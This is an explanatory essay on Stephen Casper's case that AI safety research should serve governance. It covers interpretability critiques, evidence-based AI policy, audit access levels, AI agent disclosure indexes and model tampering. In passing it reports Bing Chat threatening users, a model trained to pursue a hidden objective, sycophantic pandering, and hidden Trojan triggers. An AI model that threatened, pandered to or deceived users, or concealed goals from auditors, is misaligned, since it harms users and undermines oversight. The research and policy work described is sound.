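# Stephen Casper's argument that technical AI safety research should serve governance

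## Background and Casper's first arguments, 2022 to 2024

Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who argues that the safety of artificial intelligence depends more on the institutions that control and check it than on the behaviour of the models themselves. If he is right, many technical safety researchers should switch to producing the tools and evidence needed for oversight, which include evidence for regulators, methods for auditors, safeguards that survive tampering, and ways of holding developers to account. He developed the argument piece by piece in blog posts and research papers from 2022 to 2026, and some parts of it have much better support than others.

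Casper earned his doctorate at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Before that, he interned at UC Berkeley with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who mentions this in a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2023). His faculty biography at Harvard Kennedy School also lists a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and work as a writer for the International AI Safety Report. He says in the biography that he has never worked for big tech and never will. He joined the Kennedy School in the summer of 2026 to teach methods courses and electives on AI governance, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI may change public policy, how we lead* (2026).

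Three terms recur in Casper's work. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and intentions of those who build or operate it. The definition doesn't require those goals to be good, and much of Casper's argument depends on this. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, incentives and oversight that shape how people build and use AI. Technical AI governance is technical research that helps people make, check or enforce rules for AI. Examples include a test that lets an outside inspector find a hidden flaw in a company's model and a measurement of how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. By April 2025, Casper's biography for SCAI (2025), an AI conference in Singapore, listed technical AI governance as his field.

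### The 2022 argument about perpetual risk

In December 2022, Casper was still doing alignment research but publicly questioned whether he should work on something else. *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* begins with a hope he traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that humanity needs to get transformative AI (TAI) right only once. The post uses TAI to mean AI powerful enough to do catastrophically dangerous things. On this view, extinction is permanent and a flourishing future might be too, so a single success with aligned AI would settle everything after it. Casper granted that this could happen but doubted that alignment alone would achieve it. He expanded on that doubt in a 2025 post on AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge.

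His central concept is the "TAI regime", the set of actors that controls transformative AI, whether human institutions, AI institutions or both. He argues that the acute danger ends only when this regime meets certain requirements, and that each unmet requirement substantially raises the chance of perpetual risk.

The regime must first be exclusive, keeping out anyone who would cause havoc with the technology, much as the world tries to keep nuclear weapons from some actors. Casper thought this would be hard because AI developers reach similar results at about the same time. He pointed to five systems for generating images or video, released between April and November 2022 by developers that included OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Meta. A leader would have few good ways to shut out close rivals. Espionage is illegal, antitrust law may prevent the leader from crushing competitors, and some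 rivals will be in other countries. If several actors share control, they must also agree on who bears the burden of keeping others out.

The next requirement is benevolence, meaning that the regime must want a stable and good future rather than something evil or short-sighted. Casper argued from precedent that this is hard to count on. Fossil fuel companies show that someone will usually do what is profitable even when it endangers the planet, and most billionaires do not turn to altruism once they have more money than they could ever spend. Safe systems may also cost more to build than unsafe ones, a difference alignment researchers call the alignment tax, and developers who bear this extra cost may lose to those who don't.

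A regime that is exclusive and benevolent today must also stay that way, a requirement Casper called stability. Constitutions and checks on power help, but corruption is common, and control over much of the world would strongly tempt anyone inside the regime who wanted power. The longest-lived continuous government he could name, the Venetian republic, lasted 1,100 years and changed a great deal in that time.

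The fourth requirement is alignment, which has two parts. Outer alignment means specifying an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective and no other. Casper called both hard but said little else about them. The last requirement is resilience, the ability to respond to disasters and survive them. Casper counted it among the five things that need to be true, but he also described it as "really nice to have" and left it out of the summary at the top of the post.

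He then sorted safety work into three strategies. One is to make safer AI easier to build. Alignment research is the main example, but this strategy also includes spreading healthy norms among developers. Another is to make less safe AI harder to build, through regulatory agencies, audits of companies and models, "painful bureaucracy" around risky systems, pressure on hardware supply chains, and avoiding arms races. (His later work calls some of these process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work.) The third is to respond to problems as they arise, for instance by giving governments the power to detect dangerous projects quickly and act against the firms behind them. This assumes there would be time to respond, and Casper thought there might be, since an AI system trying to gain influence over the world would face many of the same obstacles that people, companies and countries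 do.

Casper's conclusion follows from comparing the two lists. Making safer AI easier to build secures only the alignment requirement. Exclusivity and benevolence depend on making unsafe AI harder to build, while stability and resilience depend on the capacity to respond. Yet the most common safety work, and the work most likely to captivate researchers, falls under the first strategy. Casper judged the other two strategies to be at least as important, mostly matters of governance, and relatively neglected.

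Casper's argument that alignment is not enough is hard to fault. It is a much weaker reason for any particular researcher to move from alignment to governance, because that choice also depends on how much difference the researcher could make in each, which Casper did not estimate. He said himself that some of the governance requirements may be nearly impossible to meet. Regulation is also only loosely connected to benevolence. Audits can restrain a reckless company, but nothing on his list would make the people in charge want a good future.

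The first objection in the comments came from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who doubted that this was a problem of AI governance. If technology keeps making irreversible destruction easier, he argued, the world needs a general way to govern destructive technologies, of which AI is only one. He was not convinced that a community focused on AI should take on that general problem, and he saw narrower work on a single technology as a way to delay the need for a general solution. Christiano (2016) had already accepted in *Handling destructive technology* that solving the control of AI merely delays the inevitable need for global coordination, but held that the work still seems high-impact. His comment suggests that this is because a failure of alignment could itself be the catastrophe, while success gives the world an unknown amount of time before the next danger, and more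 time allows more political change.

Casper replied that nearly everything under his second strategy, and much under the third, has a form specific to AI, such as auditing models or monitoring the supply of AI hardware. But he declined to say whether perpetual risk is mostly a problem of AI governance or of governance in general. This is a retreat from the post's summary, which calls it largely an AI governance problem. His reply also leaves unanswered Christiano's point about buying time, which is a reason to work on alignment even for someone who accepts all five requirements.

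Another commenter argued that alignment might deliver benevolence too. A party far more capable than everyone else can ignore laws and contracts, so the outcome depends on its goals, and a method that aligned even such a party would also solve easier cases, like keeping a state faithful to its citizens. Casper conceded a narrower point, that research which makes safe AI cheaper to build lowers the alignment tax and so makes benevolent developers more competitive. He limited the concession to research that specifically helps people trying to build safer AI. Alignment in itself does not favour them, since a powerful system well aligned to a terrorist's goals would be a disaster.

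### What interpretability research should be judged by

Casper next criticized interpretability, the kind of technical safety work he knew best. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models, and its mechanistic branch tries to reverse-engineer the computations they have learned. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Casper (2023) first made the case for the field. He wrote that any test short of deployment is only a proxy for how a system will behave, and that ordinary test sets can miss biases or deception, or even reward them. Tools for looking inside models would let people search for problems they had not thought to test for.

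By then there was plenty of interpretability research. Casper cited a dataset of 5,199 papers, and he and his co-authors had surveyed more than 300. But he could not find engineers making much use of the results. He called the field "not very productive", admitted that the phrase was bait, and defended it in the following parts of the sequence. He wrote there that much of the work relied on hand-picked examples, toy models and large amounts of expert labour, and that researchers too often judged their own explanations by intuition.

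Casper proposed judging interpretability tools by how well they perform tasks an engineer would care about. A good tool should let its user predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, edit the model to change what it does, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job. It should be compared with other methods on the same terms, with no credit for being difficult or elegant. Casper helped build a benchmark on this principle, which he discussed with Filan. It tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, hidden rules that make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Whoever plants the Trojan knows the right answer and can check whether a tool has found it. Later in the sequence, Casper also recommended trying such tools on real systems, partly because that would make the tools easier to use in audits and therefore in policy.

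Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a lack of useful tools is acceptable if the research belongs to a clear plan whose other components do not exist yet. Casper said he knew of no such research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested Anthropic's work on superposition, the way networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Anyone hoping to trace a language model's computations has to deal with superposition first. Greenblatt's point is fair, and it means that usefulness today cannot be the only test of basic research. But Greenblatt also worried that many people were working from a rough intuition that interpretability must help somehow, and he thought it plausible that the area already received too much effort.

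Anthropic's approach to superposition used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each one matches a concept people can recognise. On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions, with probabilities, about what Anthropic's next paper on the method would achieve. When the paper appeared on 21 May, he praised its experiments and judged that it had met three of the ten. For example, it had identified features relevant to safety, but had not found and removed a harmful behaviour in a way that competed with other techniques. He complained of cherry-picked demonstrations and missing comparisons, and wrote that he was starting to wonder whether the research agenda was safety washing, presenting work as safety research when it mainly serves a company's image or products.

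Casper's score for the paper was less damning than his tone. He had assigned a probability p to each thing the paper might do, and he gave it 1 − p points if it did that thing and −p points if it did not. The total therefore equals the number of successes minus the sum of his probabilities. It came to −0.74, which means he had expected 3.74 successes and the paper had three. Every prediction also fell on the right side of 50%. A shortfall of less than one success in ten predictions is weak evidence that the paper disappointed, and no evidence about anyone's motives.

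The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the complaint that nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Casper thought the way Anthropic promoted its research had contributed to this claim. Readers objected that Anthropic's scientists had carefully listed what remained unsolved and that the investors were responsible for their own false statement. Casper called these points "basically fair", but he still held that sweeping headline claims encourage such misunderstandings, which matters if regulators are to rely on technical research.

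Later results mostly support his criticism of the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported in 2025 on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted directly to a model's internal activity, and the team gave fundamental research on the autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a case study in which the autoencoders sometimes performed best on single datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the true features in advance, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them.

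Some evidence supports the other side. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them what was wrong. This was very close to the test with a planted flaw that Casper had asked for in 2023. Three teams found the objective, but they used sparse autoencoders along with other techniques, so their success does not show how much the autoencoders helped.

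Casper's forecasting record is mixed. In October 2024 a public prediction market gave a 63% chance that sparse autoencoders or a related method would beat other techniques on a practical task within a year, and he thought the figure surprisingly low. The Google DeepMind result went against that optimism. His advice on how to judge such tools has held up better, because the researchers who reported the disappointing results were comparing sparse autoencoders with simple alternatives on practical tasks, as he had urged. Nanda, who by 2025 ran the Google DeepMind team, told the interviewer Wiblin that he had given up hoping to reverse-engineer models fully and now saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. Casper did not abandon the field either, and in January 2025 he co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

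### AI companies as misaligned systems

In the same October 2024 post, Casper wondered whether he had worried too much that interpretability would fail and too little about what would happen if it worked. Tools for understanding models can also help companies make them more capable, and he had very limited confidence that the leading companies would use them only for good.

He had given his reasons that February in *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* (Casper, 2024), which examined OpenAI and Microsoft, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and Meta for the faults that alignment researchers fear in a future AI system. He argued that companies have to please investors and customers, and that their interests only partly overlap with those of humanity. They seek money, computing hardware and political influence, much as a misaligned AI might seek power as a means to other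 ends. They are also secretive, and they assure the public that safety comes first, which he thought could not always be true.

His most concrete example concerned corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In November 2023 OpenAI's board voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but employees and investors pushed back until he was reinstated and the board was restructured. The board had formal authority over the company but failed when it tried to use it. The case for deception is weaker. It rests on one statement by OpenAI, that its models' word-for-word repetition of training text was a rare bug, and Casper himself thought the companies were more likely to mislead by omission than by lying.

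He added that Anthropic was more responsible than the others by almost every standard, and that he was not calling for anyone to shut the companies down. He wanted more open criticism of their influence over alignment research, since they employ many of the field's researchers and publish much of its leading work.

A commenter who disclosed a job at Google DeepMind answered by rewriting one of Casper's paragraphs with "AI safety researchers" in place of the companies. The commenter argued that researchers also need money and that their values and backgrounds don't represent humanity either, so Casper's standard, taken literally, would condemn the alignment community as thoroughly as the companies. Casper agreed that the points apply to individuals, but not that they are comparably worrying there, because no single researcher has a company's intelligence, money or power. He appealed to Goodhart's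 law, the tendency of a proxy for a goal to diverge from the goal when someone pursues the proxy hard, to argue that a slightly wrong aim does much more damage when a powerful actor pursues it than when a weak one does.

The reply answers the objection but weakens the analogy. If power is what makes these faults dangerous, the resemblance to rogue AI adds little, and the worry extends to any powerful body that nobody can check, including governments and the exclusive regime that Casper had asked for in 2022. Outsiders would need to see what such a body was doing to correct it. According to Casper, AI companies in early 2024 offered outsiders little beyond model cards, the summary documents that accompany a new model, and kept their data, methods and internal decisions private.

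## Evidence for regulators: the 2025 paper on evidence-based AI policy

A year after he compared AI companies to misaligned systems, Casper proposed laws that would make the companies reveal more about their work. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that wants evidence about AI should begin by passing rules that produce it. When they wrote in February 2025, many politicians and researchers were arguing that governments should learn more before they legislate.

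### The case for waiting

Much of that argument concerned SB 1047, a California bill on the dangers of advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new kinds of rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were also sceptical, arguing that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate.

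Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors put the position more carefully in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies and set four milestones for researchers and policymakers: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use, because nobody could say when researchers had reached them and an existing database of AI risks arguably satisfied the first one already. In a footnote, they acknowledged that Bommasani's group also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, but objected that the group gave regulators no particular role in them.

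### Six biases in the evidence

Waiting for evidence before regulating AI makes sense if evidence of harm will turn up when there is harm to find. Casper and his co-authors doubt that it will, and they list six biases in the evidence the AI community produces.

The first is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind it, so outside researchers could not learn from them. This incident shows that a company could withhold such lessons even after a very public failure, but not how often companies do so.

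Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people survives that training. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked how capable a model was in general.

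The paper relies on an engineering analogy for dangers without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount safety warnings. A clean record is poor evidence about a kind of failure that has not happened yet. But the analogy does not help distinguish real unprecedented dangers from imaginary ones, which was the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised.

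The next two biases concern the researchers. Most come from a few countries and may overlook harms elsewhere. Western work on fairness, for example, concentrates on race and gender, but caste, religion and language also matter a great deal in India. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a popular essay that makes much the same case as the paper, cites a 2022 study of India that tested sentiment models, which rate text as positive or negative. Their output shifted significantly with regional, religious and caste identities. Research culture may also matter. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more values related to performance than to ethical principles and user rights. According to Hiscott, only 2% of the papers mentioned any negative potential. These data describe what researchers chose to write about before 2020, and a paper can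 report its measurements correctly without mentioning harm.

The last bias is industry's influence on research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite Hiscott, who reports a study of a handful of prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Neither fact shows that industry ties changed anyone's findings. Casper and colleagues argue that they might, by analogy with tobacco and fossil fuel producers, who paid for biased science and then told legislators that the evidence was too uncertain to act on. They print three statements urging delay, one each about tobacco, climate change and AI, and invite readers to guess which is which.

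The exercise is effective, but people with good reasons to wait would use the same words. The paper also reports that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose, including Meta's vice president of AI research and a cofounder of Databricks. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the article's proposed standard of evidence is right. The blog version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* goes further and says that industry papers are sometimes safety washing, a charge Casper later extended to much of alignment research.

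Hiscott concedes that the tobacco analogy has limits, since some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products. She offers the cynical explanation that they want regulators to see them as the only people able to solve the problem. If she is right, industry influence can exaggerate risks as well as hide them, but Casper's list contains only biases that hide them. The list still supports the more modest claim that a lack of evidence of harm is weak reassurance when the people best placed to find harm have little reason to look for it and no duty to report it.

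### Process regulation and substantive regulation

The paper's central distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They argue that the same lack of understanding is a reason to adopt process rules.

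The argument depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a government bans a use of AI that turns out to be harmless, people lose its benefits, and the less the government knows, the more likely it is to make this mistake. A reporting requirement is about equally burdensome whether or not the system is dangerous, and the information it produces is most useful when regulators know the least.

Casper and his co-authors apply this to compute thresholds, which trigger a rule for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They agree with critics that computation is a poor proxy for danger, and say that a substantive rule, such as a ban on deploying certain models in certain ways, would need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can revise. But if the rule only requires developers to register models with the government, a company whose harmless model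 exceeds the threshold just does some unnecessary paperwork. They call that risk practically negligible compared with the long list of dangers that AI might pose to society.

They are probably right about registration, but they should have compared the burden of a rule with the part of the danger it removes, and registration by itself removes very little. A government learns only that a model exists and who built it. The paper also discusses only models that a threshold catches by mistake. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that regulators would want to know about, and an official who relied on the register could be falsely reassured. Both problems are reasons to update the threshold and to ask for more than registration, but not reasons against registering models.

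The distinction does not settle when the evidence would be good enough for substantive rules. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had suggested an answer while discussing the blueprint proposed by Bommasani's group. Governments and companies could agree in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, certain restrictions will follow. For instance, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer might have to show that a determined user could not get such advice from it. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone has to keep testing for the capability, and Transformer doubted that companies under competitive pressure would keep their promises to do so unless the law required it. Rules that require testing are process regulation, and under this plan the test results would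 trigger substantive regulation.

### Fifteen objectives and seven jurisdictions

The paper's proposals are meant to be useful whichever risks turn out to matter. Nine of the 15 objectives would require developers of frontier systems, the most advanced ones, to provide documentation. A developer would register each system, describe its intended uses and scale, assess its risks, have an independent party assess them, and explain how it plans to reduce them. It would also report on how people use the system after release, security measures, computing resources, and any procedures for shutting the system down.

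To make sure that somebody reads the documents, one objective would give regulators the full versions and the public a redacted one, and another would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining four are a government institute to research risks and evaluate systems, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

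Casper and colleagues then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The counts below come from their table and are as of February 2025. "Proposed only" covers measures that a bill or draft rule would have fully or partly met.

| Jurisdiction | In full | In part | Proposed only | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
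| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Having an AI institute was the only objective that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States all met. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act had failed in a House of Commons committee. The two American proposals were parts of a draft rule on reporting models and computing power, which was in doubt because President Trump had revoked the executive order it was based on.

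All six of Brazil's entries depended on Bill 2338, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 but which is still not law. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported in August that the Chamber of Deputies had missed a vote planned for 27 May and had not set a new date. Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the Chamber in November.

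The European Union had already enacted its AI Act when the table was compiled, and the main change since then has been in enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

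In the United States, California took the largest step towards the paper's objectives. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections. The frameworks must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). These duties correspond to at least five of Casper's objectives. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions to follow in 2027, according to the National Law Review. Longterm Wiki's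 *SB 53*, a weaker source than the law firms, says that the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with over 10^26 operations, and that each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The paper's objectives call for legal duties, so voluntary access only partly meets them.

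Newsom's two decisions fit the paper's distinction fairly well. He had demanded evidence before regulating, and a year later he signed a law that consists largely of duties to document and report. But the bill he vetoed was partly procedural too. According to Transformer, SB 1047 would have made companies write and keep safety commitments without dictating their content. There is also no sign that Casper's paper influenced the new law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* traces the law to the governor's own working group, and notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, neither of which the final law requires.

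### How required documents could change what companies do

Casper and colleagues expect the documents to inform regulators and also to make companies more careful. They call this second result the 7D effect, short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". "Discoverable" is a legal term for material that the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see.

Suppose the law requires a company to assess its model's risks, and the assessment identifies a serious danger. If the company releases the model anyway and somebody gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can obtain the assessment and use it in court to show that the company knew about the danger. The company can foresee this, so it has a reason to deal with the danger before release. If courts can also compare its precautions with its competitors', it has a reason not to fall behind them.

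Without the requirement, the threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from writing down dangers, because doing so creates evidence against them. The paper quotes published legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which Ford lost in court after discussing a risk internally. Companies may still publish safety information voluntarily, but they can select whatever makes them look good.

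The argument explains well why voluntary disclosure is not enough. Its prediction about mandatory disclosure is less certain, because legal advice and a court case show that companies fear documents but don't show that requiring companies to write them makes products safer. A company could comply with a shallow assessment that finds nothing. If its competitors did the same, comparing their documents in court would only confirm a low standard. The best protection against this is to have outsiders assess the model, publish the results and let courts use them. Yet no jurisdiction in the February 2025 table fully met any of those three objectives, and none even partly met the one about courts. California then left mandatory audits out of SB 53. The 7D effect therefore remains largely untested for AI. Independent assessment would also require giving auditors enough access to find what a company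 has missed, and Casper was already researching such access.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that process rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that such rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Hiscott adds that technology companies have broken voluntary safety agreements before, so a law would mostly hold them to their own standards. This answers the objection well for the largest companies, but less well for a smaller developer that crosses a threshold, because the same paperwork is a larger share of its costs.

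Another worry is that process rules will lead to harsher ones. Casper and his co-authors answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. That answers the worry about new legislation, which somebody has to propose and pass, but not the worry about liability, which the objection also mentions. Courts could use the documents as soon as they existed, and the 7D effect depends on companies fearing that. Casper and his co-authors cannot fully maintain both that process rules require little more than paperwork and that they will push companies to change their products. If the rules succeed, some companies will delay or cancel systems, and a few of those systems will have been harmless. These losses may well be justified, but they are a larger burden than the one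 in the registration example.

By July 2025 Bommasani and his colleagues had moved much closer to Casper's view. They warned that industries such as tobacco had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction, and cited Casper's paper in the same passage. They urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. This time they also listed many of their own company ties. Some differences remained. They still wanted policy to focus on marginal risk, and they warned against relying entirely on computation or cost to decide who must comply. They also stressed defences outside AI, such as controls on companies that sell biological materials. But the two groups now agreed that governments should use policy to generate evidence, and their remaining dispute was mostly about which duties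 to impose and on whom.

Some people who lobby for AI rules make a more fundamental criticism. They think the main obstacle is a lack of political will, since governments have failed to adopt even cheap precautions that experts have recommended for years. They estimate that the United States has more than three AI governance researchers for every advocate, so further research mostly adds proposals that few officials will ever hear about. Brazil's experience partly supports this view. TozziniFreire attributes the delay there to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar, and better measurements of AI risk would not have changed that calendar.

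Casper's history of tobacco supports the same point. The paper ends with S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s and helped the company deny and delay. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". As Hiscott notes, the company was concealing evidence of the dangers of smoking. A duty to disclose could have brought that evidence out sooner, but legislators would have had to impose the duty despite the industry's opposition and before seeing the evidence.

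## Technical research meant for auditors and regulators, 2024 to 2026

A law that requires outside assessment of AI models achieves little if assessors lack good tests or cannot see the information they need. Much of Casper's technical research since 2024 addresses these two problems.

Reuel, Bucknall, Casper and colleagues (2024) mapped the wider field in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They point out that such research can also show where a new rule is needed. Their map covers six kinds of work: assessing systems, giving outsiders access to them, verifying what developers claim, securing models and hardware, turning policy goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the industry as a whole. Each contains unsolved problems, such as how to confirm where a computer chip is located or how to let outsiders study private training data. They warn that solving every problem would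 not solve AI governance, and that some of the tools could do harm, for example if a government used hardware monitoring to spy on legitimate users.

### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for testing AI systems and sorts them by the access they require.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal |
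|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | Failures the auditor thinks to test for |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Weaknesses that are hard to find by trial and error |
| White-box | Examine and retrain the whole model | Dormant abilities, and the internal causes of failures |
| De facto white-box | Run the same analyses through a controlled interface, without copying the model | Nearly the same, with less risk of a leak |
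| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Careless decisions by the developer, and problems in the data |

One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers when users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many answers, but the next question might still produce a biased answer. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier cannot tell which politics the user revealed, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to them. White-box access can therefore give auditors evidence that a fault is absent, beyond a black-box test's failure to find one. This particular test would seldom provide such evidence, though, because a model that has just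 read about a user's politics will usually keep track of them for harmless reasons, such as answering a follow-up question.

Developers worry that auditors with this much access will leak models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. Auditors could work in secure rooms at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They could also follow the confidentiality rules that bind financial auditors.

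*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for black-box access. Querying a system shows how it behaves, works on any kind of model and carries fewer security risks, so the paper treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible. Casper's claim that more access allows more scrutiny is close to true by definition, since an auditor with the whole model can still query it. A regulator cannot learn from that claim how much more the auditor will find, or whether the extra findings justify granting that access.

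His other recommendation, which is easier to act on, is that audit reports should state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A regulator or court could then tell whether auditors who reported "we found no dangerous capability" had searched the model or only asked it questions. Without that information, a weak audit may do harm by creating undeserved trust in the system.

Even a thorough audit applies only to the version of the model the auditors examined. Ben Bucknall, one of Casper's co-authors, raised this problem at a March 2026 conference described in FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). Companies can change the model behind a service without notice, and users have no reliable way to tell.

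As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, and Casper and his co-authors thought companies had strong incentives to keep it that way unless the law required more. Voluntary access would still be a weaker safeguard than the one Casper borrowed from finance, where American auditors must register with an oversight board and obey legal limits on conflicts of interest. A private agreement between a company and its assessor cannot provide that independence by itself.

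### What developers disclose about AI agents

Casper has also helped measure how much companies voluntarily disclose about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human involvement. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) recorded public information about 67 agents that were available by the end of 2024, and invited the developers to correct the entries. They found documentation for 70% of the agents and public code for 49%. Only 19% had a public safety policy, 7.5% had published results of internal safety evaluations, and 9% had published results of external ones.

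Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), including Casper as a senior author, repeated the exercise in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covering 30 prominent agents in more depth. Eight of the questions for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Four agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself, while nine had reported scores on capability tests. The researchers call this selective reporting a weaker form of safety washing.

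The researchers found public information on all eight safety questions for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six agents appeared to websites much like an ordinary person's browser.

The two indexes cannot show whether disclosure improved, because the first included many academic projects and the second selected popular products and large companies. Missing information doesn't prove that a company skipped a test. The second index counted only information about the agent, so a developer that relied on a well-tested model from another company could still have blank entries. Staufer and colleagues made this choice because an agent's tools, memory and permissions create risks that tests of the underlying model may miss.

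Legislators can use these figures directly when deciding whether voluntary disclosure is enough, and the figures suggest it is not. Courts could also use them to compare one developer's documents with its competitors', as Casper's 2025 policy paper proposed.

### Testing a model by modifying it

An auditor who gets white-box access can tamper with the model, either by training it further or by altering its internal activity while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can do the same. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated how well safeguards survive tampering, and whether evaluators could use tampering to anticipate weaknesses in models that users can only prompt.

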